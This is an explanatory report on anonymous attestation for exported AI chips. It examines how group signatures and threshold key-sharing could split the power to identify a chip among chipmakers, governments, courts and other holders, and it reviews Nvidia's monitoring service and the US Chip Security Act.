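# Who should hold the power to unmask an AI chip

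## What it means to unmask a chip, and who could hold the power

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their sale abroad, and researchers have proposed treaties under which rival states would limit how anyone uses them. Both export rules and treaties depend on knowing where the chips are, and sometimes what they are computing, long after they leave the factory. Chips can supply some of that information by sending signed reports. But if each chip signs under its own identity, whoever receives the reports can keep a running inventory of the owner's hardware, which few companies or governments want a foreign power to have.

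Cryptography lets a chip prove that it belongs to a known set of genuine chips, and report its location or activity, without revealing which chip it is. If something looks wrong, a designated group can later identify the chip that produced the anonymous report. This is unmasking, which cryptographers call "opening". The mathematics works regardless of who is in the group, but the group's membership largely determines whether a chip's owner, its host country or a rival state has any reason to accept the arrangement.

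### How a chip signs a report

An attestation report is a statement, signed by a chip, about its identity, configuration, location or activity. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes standards for such hardware, describes the steps. Each device has a unique pair of keys built in, one private and one public, and the vendor vouches for them with a certificate. The device signs its claims with the private key and sends them, with the certificate, to a verifier, which checks the claims against a policy. The verifier must also have something to grant or withhold, because attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs reports that nobody reads.

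Location verification adds a measurement of how far a chip could be from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply sets an upper limit on the distance. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count this among the checks that the United States could put in place in about a year, using attestation features that chips already have. It gives little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a tamper-protected processor (a flexHEG) to check how an AI chip is used, says location verification is typically precise only to the level of a country. A chip with such a processor could make the result even less precise by delaying its own replies, and could then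 certify only that it is in an allowed area.

None of this needs anonymity, and ordinary attestation provides none, because the chip presents the same certificate every time.

### How a report can be anonymous

The standard tool is the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) describes two authorities: an issuer, which admits members to the group and records them on a list, and an opener, which can reveal who signed. Each member has its own signing key, but anyone can check a signature against one public key for the whole group. For AI chips, the group might be every chip of one model sold in a given year. The chipmaker would be the obvious issuer, since it puts the keys into the chips.

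In the usual construction, the signature contains an encrypted copy of the signer's identity, which only the opener can decrypt, and a proof that the encrypted identity belongs to a valid member. The verifier checks the proof and learns only that a valid member signed. Ghadafi, in *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures*, sets out what a good scheme must guarantee. One requirement, non-frameability, affects the choice of holders because it means that even if the issuer, the openers and all the other members conspire, they cannot falsely attribute a signature to an honest member. Corrupt holders can therefore expose a chip but cannot fabricate evidence against it. The guarantee assumes that each member's secret key stays secret, so a factory that generated the keys and kept copies could still sign in any chip's name.

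Opening yields only an entry in the issuer's registration table. Linking that entry to a serial number, a buyer and a building requires further records, which somebody has to keep.

Some anonymous schemes have no opener. Direct anonymous attestation, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for the security modules in ordinary computers, gives nobody the power to reverse the anonymity. Intel ran an attestation service for its processors on a related scheme called EPID until 2 April 2025. Its newer products support only attestation with ECDSA, an ordinary digital signature.

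Another design lets the chip's owner decide what to disclose. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows how a device can commit to its position in encrypted form and later reveal it, or prove only that it was inside a permitted region. One of its examples is a GPU (the type of processor most AI chips are) in a US data centre. The scheme in its main form needs quantum communication, because colluding cheats can always defeat the purely classical versions. An owner with something to hide can also decline to reveal anything, so an investigator who needs an answer from an unwilling owner needs somebody else to hold the power to unmask the chip.

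### Splitting the power into shares

If one body holds the opening key, anonymity lasts only as long as that body does not misuse it. To address this, Ghadafi proposes dividing the key among several managers. Each holder, a person or body, controls a share of the unmasking power that is useless until combined with enough others. Under a k-of-n rule, there are n shares, and any k of them are enough to unmask a chip.

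Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme shows how this is possible. For a 3-of-5 rule, the secret key is the value of a parabola at zero, and each of the five holders gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. A parabola through only two of the points could have any value at zero, so two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. For a general k, the scheme uses a curve of degree k−1.

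The holders never need to assemble the key. In Ghadafi's scheme, each holder computes a partial result for one particular report, and anyone with access to the registration table can combine these results. Unmasking one report therefore leaves all the others anonymous. Anyone can also check whether a partial result is correct, and so detect a holder who submits an incorrect one.

Holders can also block unmasking by withholding their shares. If b holders refuse, n−b shares remain, and unmasking fails when n−b is less than k. A blocking group therefore needs at least n−k+1 shares, which is three in a 3-of-5 scheme.

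| Rule | Shares needed to unmask | Shares needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n+1, so with a fixed number of holders, every step that makes unmasking harder to abuse also makes it easier to obstruct. The trade-off is between wrongful unmasking and blocked unmasking. Wrongful unmasking happens when enough holders recover an identity without proper grounds, whether through collusion, coercion or theft of their shares. Blocked unmasking happens when the grounds are good but too few holders supply their shares, because they refuse or have lost them. In principle, adding holders raises both numbers, provided that more independent holders can be found.

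Even experts can lose keys. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research ran its 2025 election under a 3-of-3 rule. One trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could decrypt the result. The association had to void the election and rerun it under a 2-of-3 rule. Heise's *WTF*, a German news report, suggests that the association had considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking itself out. The new rule tolerates one lost key, but it also lets any two trustees read the votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024), writing about elections generally, observe that human trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly.

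Outsiders can't tell whether someone has lost a share or is refusing to use it. A government could therefore block an unmasking without admitting it by claiming to have lost its share. A learned society can take its trustee's word that a loss was an accident, but a state that suspects a rival of hiding chips has much less reason to accept such a claim.

### Who might hold a share

Six candidates come up, and each brings some power that it has already.

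A chipmaker such as Nvidia has manufacturing records that show which key went into which chip and who first bought it. These records are less complete after the first sale, because many chips pass through distributors and then many scattered resellers. The exporting government is the state whose law controls the chip's sale abroad, today mainly the United States. It has legal power to attach conditions to an export licence, demand documents from exporters and prosecute. The host state, where the chip is located, has physical access. Its police can enter the data centre, and its border guards can turn a foreign inspector away.

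An international agency can do only what its member states have agreed to in a treaty. Judges can decide whether the grounds for unmasking are good enough, and officials of their own state must normally obey them. Independent trustees, such as auditors or academics, have little besides a reputation for independence. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited private auditors check exported chips, though the United States has no system for accrediting them yet. Cryptographers have also proposed mixed panels. Ghadafi describes an earlier scheme in which a judge and designated "fairness authorities" must act together to trace a signer.

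Counting the individual members of such a panel can mislead, because one government may be able to compel several of them. Suppose that an American chipmaker, the US Department of Commerce, a US federal judge, an international agency and the host state share the power under a 3-of-5 rule. If the US government can compel the first three, it can unmask any report by itself and block any unmasking that the others want. The agency and the host state then cannot change the outcome. Holders that one government can compel should therefore be counted as a single bloc, even if they are formally independent. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about cloud computing. Customers gain some protection when the hardware vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, because collusion becomes less likely, but a state that can compel the operator is much harder to defend against.

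How far a government can compel a given holder is often debatable. A federal judge might well refuse a request from the Commerce Department, but a foreign government deciding whether to accept the panel cannot rely on that, and will probably treat the judge as a holder the United States can compel.

A share also matters less to a holder who can identify the chip another way. Inspectors can walk into a data centre and read serial numbers. Of the eight treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include verification mechanisms on the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses remote location checks as an aid to an audited registry of chips. A report's network address may reveal its sender, and so may the hardware. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) draws on earlier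 techniques for recognising individual devices remotely by their graphics processors. If such methods work reliably on AI chips, a group signature does little to hide which chip signed.

These other routes fail too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already sent to China. A signed report would have been harder to fake, because a replica does not contain the private key.

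If a holder can already find the chip by a second route, it doesn't need the panel's consent and loses nothing when the panel deadlocks. Its share is then useful mainly for stopping everyone else from finding the chip.

### Two purposes

In unilateral export control, one state sets rules that buyers accept as a condition of sale. It then looks for diverted chips, meaning chips that buyers or middlemen have moved to places or users the rules forbid. The exporting government would prefer to know where every chip is at all times, so anonymity is a concession to customers and host states, who might otherwise suspect that the chips are used for surveillance. The government mostly worries that unmasking will be blocked, while the host state is more concerned about chips being unmasked wrongfully.

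In treaty verification, rivals check each other, so each side wants to protect its own chips from wrongful unmasking and to catch the other if it cheats. Neither side could rely on a panel that the other controls, and if either side could block the panel, a cheater could use that power to avoid being caught. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks built for export control could later help to monitor international agreements. The measuring equipment may well be reusable, but the power to unmask would probably have to go to different holders, since a panel that suits an exporter policing its customers has no obvious appeal to a rival of equal standing.

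Unmasking a chip for either purpose requires a report from it. A smuggler who keeps a chip offline sends no reports, and if reports are fully anonymous, nobody can tell which chip is missing. Some schemes can limit each chip to one pseudonym per reporting period, so a verifier can count distinct chips and might learn that 990 out of 1,000 had reported. But to identify the missing ten from the reports, the holders of the unmasking power would have to unmask the other 990, and every honest owner would lose the anonymity the scheme promised.

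No AI chip in use appears to have an unmasking power split among several holders, and no published proposal for AI chips appears to name the people or bodies who would hold the shares. The closest hardware feature is multiparty control, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists among possible chip features. It requires several parties to sign before a frontier training run can begin, so it divides power over using chips but not over identifying them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are also the least mature. The closest evidence about holders therefore comes from cases in which companies, governments, courts and inspectorates have held, or have been proposed to hold, a comparable power over chips, bank records, private messages or nuclear sites.

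## Nvidia: the chipmaker as holder

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, is the candidate closest to already having the power to unmask them. Its chips sign attestation reports under their own identities, so Nvidia can tell which chip produced any report it receives. A scheme with anonymous reports would take away that ability, but might give Nvidia a share of the power to unmask. Whether it should get a share depends on how much it sees today and who can tell it what to do.

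### From the factory to the dashboard

Nvidia gives each data-centre GPU the certified key pair that ordinary attestation requires, so a signed report shows which chip sent it.

Fleet Intelligence, the company's monitoring service, builds on that key. As Nvidia described it in May 2026, a customer installs a software agent on the servers that contain the GPUs. The agent collects signed measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand, and work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper chips, Fleet Intelligence offers monitoring without attestation.

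The agent also streams other data to Nvidia's cloud, including power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and network health. Customers see the results on a portal that Nvidia hosts on NGC, its cloud platform. The agent can't change anything on the server it runs on. Nvidia publishes its source code, so customers can check what data the agent sends, but not what happens to that data on Nvidia's servers. Nvidia says it will gather anonymous fault signals from all its installed chips to help predict failures, but doesn't say which of its employees can look up a particular customer's machines.

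It is less clear how the service establishes location. The portal groups machines enrolled at the same site into "compute zones", which seems to leave the customer to declare where the machines are. Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, summarizing a Reuters report from December 2025, describes an independent check that estimates a chip's country from the delay in its communication with Nvidia-run servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off a smuggled chip, but could probably use the data to work out how the chip reached its location.

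The software was optional at first, so smugglers were unlikely to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Their records will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. At the time of the announcement, the service covered just over 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

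Unlike anonymous reports, named reports also show which enrolled chips have stopped reporting. Nvidia can compare the reports with its sales records and ask the provider about any missing GPU, as long as it knows what the provider bought.

### What Nvidia has said about tracking

In August 2025, days after Beijing questioned the company about its H20 chip, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. When it announced its monitoring software that December, it said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology.

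These statements are consistent with everything above. The hardware carries an identity, and software that the customer installs uses that identity and Nvidia's servers to locate the chip. But a foreign cloud provider that has to install the software may not care much whether the location comes from the hardware or the software.

Nvidia has been less consistent about whether it can track chips. According to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*, the company said in 2025 that it could not track its products after sale. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that year that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

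Foster went further in an interview with MIT Technology Review in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill he cosponsors. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called those requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine. He did not ask its representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

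That is the recollection of one legislator who wants the bill to pass, but it fits what happened next. Eighteen days after the magazine published the interview, Nvidia made a location tool compulsory for a class of foreign customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Technical difficulty is therefore a weak reason for keeping Nvidia out of an unmasking scheme.

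### Intel's opposite choice

Intel gave up the power to identify its own processors when it adopted EPID, the anonymous scheme without an opener. Intel cryptographers Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li published the scheme in 2007.

In the published design, a processor joining the group generates a secret number f, and the issuer signs a credential for f without seeing it. Every later signature contains a value B, a second value K = B^f, and a proof that the signer has a credential for the same f. Nobody can feasibly compute f from B and K. Intel therefore knew which processors it had admitted, but could not tell which of them had produced a given signature.

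Intel could still expel a processor. If someone extracted a processor's secret f and it became public, Intel could put f on a blacklist, and anyone could then recognise that processor's signatures, including old ones, by checking whether B^f equals K. If Intel had only a suspicious signature, it could blacklist that. Every processor then had to prove, each time it signed, that its secret had not produced the blacklisted signature. The processor that had produced it could not, so it lost access to any service that required attestation, even though nobody had learned which processor it was.

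A similar mechanism on AI chips could cut a diverted chip off from updates or cloud services without unmasking it. But export investigators usually want to know who bought the chip and who passed it on, and cutting it off anonymously gives them no serial number to start from.

In Intel's service for server and desktop processors, companies that relied on EPID sent the signatures to Intel for checking. Intel could see who was asking but could not tell from the signature which processor had produced it. Under the ECDSA attestation that replaced EPID, each machine has its own certificate, so a verifier can recognise it, but a data centre can run the checks on its own servers without sending each report to Intel. Few data-centre operators missed the anonymity, probably because they already know which machines they own. But when an AI chip reports to a foreign government, the verifier is the party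 from whom the owner wants to hide the inventory.

### An interest in not looking

Nvidia has obvious qualifications to hold this power. Its engineers can tell a forged report from a firmware bug, and it has manufacturing and sales records. It can also act quickly. It imposed Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds by press release, while the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, had not passed eighteen months later.

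Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, including those that buyers later divert, and its public statements have tended to play diversion down. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said he saw no evidence that AI chips were being diverted into China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). That December, after reports that smugglers had built data centres to deceive Nvidia and then dismantled them, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that such smuggling "seems farfetched" (*Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*). In October 2026 the company was still calling known diversion "insignificant" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*). On 3 December 2026, however, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia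 chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over possible diversion. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) relays a Reuters finding that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025. The documents do not prove that any equipment reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia had at some point put the company on its own no-sell list. The technology commentator Nick Patience, who watched the hearing, noted that Huang repeatedly could not recall when he learned of this. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting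 them.

This evidence shows that a company can have unmatched records and still be slow to draw an unwelcome conclusion from them, though it doesn't show that Nvidia knowingly ignored smuggling. Such slowness matters most if Nvidia decides when to investigate. If someone else flags a suspicious report and Nvidia only has to supply its share, a refusal would be visible and have legal consequences. Nvidia's commercial interest is therefore a strong reason not to let it start or block investigations alone, but a weaker reason to deny it any share.

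### Orders from Washington

For a foreign owner, the more serious worry is that the US government could use Nvidia's share as its own. Huang did little to ease that worry when he told the senators that the government sets policy, that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully", and that the company was committed to sharing information with the US government. Nvidia has also created a global intelligence team, with prior government experience, to work with the national security community.

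Nvidia's ties to the US government are political as well as legal. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 amid questions about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump called Huang twice while he was out, and that Vice President Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that "allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

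Nvidia may also influence the US government. According to Bot Mutiny, MIT Technology Review cited a New York Times report that a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed had stopped after Nvidia became involved. If that third-hand account is right, the company and the government are even less useful as checks on each other.

American companies sometimes resist government demands. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. But Apple could resist in public because it knew about the order and was free to discuss it. Foreign buyers can't count on either condition, as the history of Crypto AG shows.

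Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments during the second half of the twentieth century. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The agencies had the company sell many customers machines with weakened encryption so they could read the messages. Most of the staff did not know. The BND sold its stake in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The full story came out only in 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published it.

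Customers chose Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral, so the country where a holder is based proves little about who controls it. The owners also never needed to order Crypto AG to hand over its customers' keys, because they controlled the design of the machines. Similarly, even if Nvidia held no share, a compromised chipmaker could keep copies of the chips' private keys or supply the holders with software that leaks their shares. To guard against this, the other holders would have to write or inspect their own software, and somebody they trust would have to watch how the factory makes the keys.

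There is no evidence that any intelligence agency secretly controls Nvidia, a listed company under far closer public scrutiny than Crypto AG ever was. But the Crypto AG case shows that buyers can fail to detect such control for decades.

### How much trust a seller can lose

A chipmaker known to hold tracking powers may also lose customers. Fortune (2025) reports that when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, they cited claims that the company had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Any safety concern in Beijing could threaten the chip's sales in China.

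Buyers with fewer alternatives have reacted more mildly. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new US rules "another hurdle" and worried that they could vilify a whole region. But he said the firm would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help his customers get approved for chips.

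Crypto AG's customers behaved much the same way. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Several governments suspended their contracts after the publicity, but Iran soon went back to buying. Buyers who need a product may keep buying it despite their distrust, but they have a reason to look for a substitute, and a large state like China can afford to build one.

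### A second share for the same government

Suppose that Nvidia, the US Commerce Department and the host state are the candidates, with one share each, and that Washington can compel Nvidia.

| Holders | Rule | Can Washington unmask without the host state? | Can the host state block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Commerce, host state | 2-of-3 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, Commerce, host state | 3-of-3 | No | Yes |
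| Commerce, host state | 2-of-2 | No | Yes |

Under the 2-of-3 rule, Nvidia's share gives Washington the second share it needs. Under the 3-of-3 rule, Nvidia's share doesn't change the balance between the two governments, but it adds one more share that can be lost and one more party that can stall. Nvidia's share gives the host state no added protection under either rule.

Nvidia's share has two benefits inside the United States. A government that must go through a company's lawyers leaves a paper trail and risks a court fight. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the share also serves as a backup if Commerce loses its own. Those benefits may be enough in a scheme that only has to satisfy Americans.

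Even without a share, Nvidia could obstruct an unmasking. As the likely issuer, it would keep the registration table that links an opened report to a particular chip, and it could withhold that table. Giving every holder a copy as the chips leave the factory would remedy this. In the usual construction, the table does not identify who signed a report unless enough holders also use their shares. Nvidia could then give evidence about who bought a chip and whether a report is technically sound, without having a vote on whether to unmask the chip.

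## The US Chip Security Act: the exporting government as holder

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US government has had no reliable way to know where AI chips end up after export. The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips and let the Secretary of Commerce keep a list of where each one is and who uses it. The bill does not mention anonymous reports or shared control. If it became law as drafted, one government would hold all the power to identify chips, and its own officials would apply most of the limits on that power.

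### Three versions of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text by 42 votes to 0, according to a press release from Huizenga's office headed *UNANIMOUS*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes the bill's main clauses. In June Huizenga revised the text again and offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

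| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the checks must establish | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own report to Congress recommends |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion | Commerce may require such a report |
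| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary names. This change of standard matters for anonymity because Cotton's bill would have had licence holders report any chip they knew was not at the place named in its export licence, and checking that requires knowing which chip it is. The later versions require only evidence that a chip has not ended up in a destination of concern. A signed reply proving that some genuine chip is in Malaysia could meet that test without identifying the chip.

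The reporting duty also changed. Under Cotton's bill, a company that never looked for diverted chips would seldom have had anything to report. The March text covered every failed check, including those where a chip stopped responding, once the owner had had reasonable time to fix the fault. The June text describes the same duty but lets Commerce omit it.

Commerce would also choose the method of checking. Huizenga's amendment lists periodic on-site audits, timed signals to a trusted server, and attestations by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Commerce could approve other entities to attest, accept other methods that work, and vary the requirements by region and by company. An American cloud provider in Malaysia might vouch for its own chips while a Malaysian competitor had to undergo location checks. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or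 unannounced, so a smuggler could have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in the first days of December 2026. Its backers had earlier tried to add it to the previous year's defence bill through an amendment of August 2025, which already extended the deadline to a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the new defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

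Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee has authority over export controls, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill, so his was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law if it stays in the bill. Negotiators had yet to release the final text, which could differ from the June amendment.

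### What the Secretary could do

Cotton's bill and Huizenga's amendment both let the Secretary check who owns an exported chip and where it is, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". The Secretary may also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end-user, and require companies to supply the data.

Huizenga's amendment gives the government a broader power to demand data than Cotton's bill did, even though it loosens companies' duties to check and report. Cotton's bill applied the power to companies with an export licence or similar authorisation. The amendment extends it to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export of a covered chip. As written, that covers a server maker, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur and the firm that guards the building where the chips are housed.

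Such a record would make an unmasking panel pointless. Commerce would not need anyone's help to identify the chip behind an anonymous report if it could order resellers to disclose which chips they had sold and data centres to disclose which they were running.

No one outside the executive branch would have to approve a demand. The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy about the main requirements, but does not need their consent. The amendment contains no warrant procedure. It also carries over a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts decisions under that law from most ordinary judicial review.

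The executive would also control the waiver. The Secretary could suspend any requirement after finding that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with the problems posed by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would receive a quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance but would not vote on the waiver. Foreign governments and Nvidia could lobby for one.

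One clause addresses fears of remote shutdown by stating that nothing in the amendment "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The amendment therefore creates no duty to require a kill switch, but it does not prohibit one, and another item in the same list preserves the Secretary's other powers under export-control law. Huizenga's text also dropped an item from Cotton's bill that would have had Commerce study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips.

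The same list exempts chips in the United States, whoever owns them. A foreign company that installs its chips in Virginia would face no checks under the bill, while an American company that installs them in Malaysia would. The obvious reason is that a chip in Virginia has not been exported, but foreign hosts may reasonably ask why they should accept monitoring that Americans do not accept at home.

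Commerce's proposed regulations would have to explain how the rules apply in countries whose laws protect data privacy or require certain data to stay inside the country (data localisation). They would also have to provide flexibility where such laws require "novel or flexible approaches". For example, Commerce might let a server inside the country do the timing and send only a pass or a fail to Washington, or it might accept anonymous reports. The clause gives host states room to negotiate how the rules apply, but no right to refuse.

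### How a timed check works

Most of the debate concerns ping-based location verification, in which trusted "landmark" servers at known places time a chip's signed replies. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go out and back, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds can be no more than 150 × *t* km away. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in a Chinese data centre.

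Real signals are slower, travelling about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Cables also seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip 80 km from the server might take a millisecond to reply, which proves only that it is within 150 km. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the bill's critics, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Proving a chip's position that closely would require servers near the data centres, but export control can usually work with less precision. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes timing as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for enforcement.

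An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that smugglers could easily route location pings through proxy networks. That works against a system that trusts network addresses, but not against one that times signed replies, because a proxy in Singapore cannot sign for a chip in Shenzhen. The proxy has to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for the answer, which lengthens the delay. To make the chip seem nearer, a smuggler would have to extract its private key and install it in a machine near the server.

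A reply may be late because the network is congested, or missing because the owner has switched the machine off for repair. The check can therefore clear a chip of suspicion, but a failed check does not prove a violation. After a failure, somebody still has to call the buyer, look at the records and perhaps visit the site.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That difference now matters legally. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act, another measure bound for the defence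 bill, also targets such remote access.

A chip used in breach of this rule can pass every location check. Unmasking it would lead investigators to the buyer, but only the data centre's customer records would show who had rented it. Huizenga's amendment tells Commerce to assess ways of detecting whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the mechanisms Commerce must then require only have to detect diversion.

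### Who would run the checks

The bill does not settle who should operate the servers or who should notice that a chip has gone missing. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen took up both questions in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged location verification methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. They found pings more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections. Pings were also more cost-effective than physical inspections and would scale better as the number of chips grows. They would therefore run pings from a central system and send inspectors to investigate the leads.

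Past smuggling cases support that combination. Inventory software depends largely on what the owner enters, and video can be faked by filming replica servers like those prosecutors allege were used in the Super Micro case. An inspector who stands beside a server and has it sign a fresh challenge is harder to fool than a camera or a distant server alone.

CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial", whereas IAPS had found a software-only solution relatively cheap. The two estimates probably measure different things, since the system needs servers, a registry and people to follow up on failures as well as software on the chip. CSET expects the system to generate leads and impose costs on smugglers, which is a modest claim. It adds that significant shortcomings limit the system's net value and have received too little attention in the debate.

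CSET proposes letting each responsible company choose its own method at first, while industry tests the alternatives. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then mandate what worked best or leave the choice open. But CSET would make a single entity responsible for reporting from the outset. That entity would have to know each chip's intended location and verify it, even after the chip had changed hands several times. Otherwise the duty could pass from exporter to distributor to reseller until it reached someone with no interest in performing it.

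CSET names three candidates for that job. BIS has the licences and the legal authority, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained. A chip designer such as Nvidia has better records, but it sells the chips it would have to report. A trusted third party would have no sales to protect, but somebody would have to pay it and give it the records.

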